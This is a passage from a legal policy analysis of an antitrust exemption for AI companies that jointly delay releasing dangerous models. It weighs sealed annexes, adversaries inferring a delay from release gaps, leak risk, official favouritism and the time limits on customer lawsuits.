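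The statute should also name who in Congress may read the annex, because otherwise several committees might each demand it. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. It would be enough to name the chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's judiciary committee, with one cleared technical adviser for each party.

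In return, the companies would be immune from prosecution and triple damages for anything the public notice described. Customers could still sue for their actual losses if the safety reason proved to be a pretext.

### Inference by adversaries

Someone who has read the notice can watch the release calendar. Suppose an observer who knows of no agreement thinks there is a 2 percent chance in any quarter that the three companies are holding back a model together. Suppose also that the companies would go a whole quarter without a major release 60 percent of the time during a delay, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. After a silent quarter, the observer's estimate rises to about 20 percent. If the notice had led the observer to start at 10 percent, the same silence would raise the estimate to about 57 percent:

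(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57.

These figures are invented, but publication carries this risk even when DOJ withholds the dates. The companies could reduce it by agreeing on several triggers for a delay, such as biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests. A quarter without releases would then suggest a danger without revealing which kind. Signing and filing the agreement before any model had failed a test would also help, so the law should encourage it.

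Neither remedy would help much against a foreign intelligence service that already knew A had finished a new model, since it might infer the delay from the notice and the missing release. When revealing a delay is itself dangerous, any filing that informs customers also informs adversaries. Congress could let a judge postpone the whole notice in an extreme case, but customers would then be as uninformed as under the 2026 bill, at least for a time.

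### Vague public notices

Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd's agreement showed that immunity gives companies a reason to use broad wording. A standard form would help by requiring them to state the maximum delay, the models covered, who decides, and any other restriction. An empty or unclear entry would give no immunity.

The word "comparable" is harder to deal with because B needs to know which of its models to hold back, and a precise answer may depend on the secret test. If the notice defined a comparable model by its score, it might reveal how dangerous A's model was. A definition based on computing power could cover harmless models. The definition may therefore have to go in the annex, where the technical agency can check it. B's customers would then have to trust the agency on whether the delay needed to include B's product.

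### Leaks from government

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each reader had a 1 percent chance a year of leaking the annex or having it stolen, the yearly risk would be about 5 percent with five readers and 26 percent with thirty. Two enforcement agencies, a technical agency, a reviewer and congressional staff could easily have thirty readers among them. The law could cap the number of readers, require them to read the annex in a secure room instead of receiving copies, and make DOJ record who read what.

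Leaving the test questions and answers out of the annex matters more than any of these rules, because someone who stole it would not get the method. But the remaining text would still show that A has a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, and describe how A protects it. Writing the security section in general terms would lower that risk, although the reviewers might then miss a weakness. The government cannot check the claim without some risk, and a company with good security has some reason to worry about sharing this information with an agency whose security is worse.

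### Official favouritism

An administration could accept a weak safety claim from a company it liked, or threaten a sincere group that included a company it disliked. The people who would read the annex are also involved in other disputes with the companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. He is also a vice chair of a White House task force on how existing liability laws could apply to them. Legal 500 reports that the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division left in February 2026 and that the president nominated a successor in July. A Chamber of Commerce contributor who favoured a business review letter for AI safety agreements wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

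Sending the annex to both parties in Congress would make favouritism riskier for officials, and so would requiring DOJ to give written reasons when it ignored the technical agency's advice. Only a court should be able to remove the exemption, as under the 2026 bill.

State attorneys general could be a stronger check because they do not work for the president. National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* describes several recent mergers in which states publicly disagreed with the federal outcome or brought their own cases. They could do the same with an AI delay, which they would learn about from the public notice. They would see the finding only if they sued and a judge allowed it, since giving the annex to fifty more offices would undo the limits on leaks.

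This leaves one case without a good answer. If the president wanted the delay, perhaps to help a favoured developer catch up, and the technical agency endorsed a false finding, the states would see only a plausible notice. A member of Congress who had read the annex might suspect that the finding was false but could not safely publish the evidence.

### The four-year limit on private suits

A customer harmed on 1 March 2027 normally has until about 1 March 2031 to sue for damages. Under the 2026 bill, that deadline could pass while the notice was still sealed. Under the tiered filing, the customer could see the names and terms in the first week and the dates of the delay by 29 June 2027, leaving about three years and eight months to sue.

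However, if the reviewer agreed to keep the finding in the annex sealed in 2028, 2029 and 2030, it would stay secret until the customer's four years to sue ran out. The customer could sue earlier and ask the judge to let its lawyers read the annex under a protective order. But the lawyers would have to take the case without knowing whether the danger was real, and many would refuse. Congress could make the four years start when the finding became public, with a final limit of perhaps eight years from the delay. Without that limit, companies would face claims over decisions that few of their staff remembered, and might stop signing agreements.

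Even this rule would fail if a finding stayed dangerous for more than eight years, as some biological methods could for decades. A customer whose claim depended on such a method would have to rely on a judge reading the evidence in private.
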